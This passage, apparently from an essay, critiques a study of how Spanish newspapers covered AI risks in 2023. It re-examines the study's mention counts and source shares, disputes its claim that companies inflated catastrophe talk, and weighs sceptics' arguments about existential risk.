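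García-Orosa and colleagues link a peak of 31 mentions of risks to civilisation in May to the extinction statement, and a peak of 42 in November to the British government's AI Safety Summit. But the statement came out with only two days of May left, and the newspapers were writing far more about AI by the end of the year. There were about 11 such mentions per 100 articles in April, 10 in May and 10 in November, so the apparent rise comes almost entirely from the growing number of articles. Mentions of all risks together were most frequent in April, at 34 per 100 articles, just after the pause letter.

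Journalists and their outlets accounted for 28.6% of the voices, governments and regulators for 25.6%, and companies for 21.5%. Academics and other experts, a group that would include Estévez, made up 15.9%. Ordinary users and non-profit organisations each accounted for less than 5%.

The study suggests that some technology companies may have promoted talk of distant catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms and delay regulation. Its evidence consists of opinions that the newspapers printed. A journalist at El País offered this as one possible explanation for the manifestos, and another article speculated that Musk had signed the pause letter to buy time for a new AI company. These remarks show that some people suspected such motives, but not what the companies intended. The critics also include Max Tegmark, who heads the institute behind the pause letter. He thought companies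 gained when people worried about fairness quarrelled with people worried about extinction, which is different from thinking that the danger is invented.

Over the whole year, more than 70% of the statements concerned something other than civilisation and humanity, so the counts don't show that catastrophe crowded out everything else. In April, risks to civilisation received 25 mentions and risks to individuals 24.

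Some of those who played down the risks had interests of their own. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, compared the fears to old panics about radio and the bicycle, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen spoke of an "AI risk cult". Bill Gates called the risks real but manageable. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, said that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun argued that it was too early to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe because no such AI existed.

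Cordón and LeCun's argument relied on the danger being far away, and it has weakened as AI researchers have moved their forecasts earlier. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected instead that talk of existential risk was speculation with "really no science" behind it. Faster progress does not refute this objection, because a system can become very capable without anyone having shown that it would cause a catastrophe.
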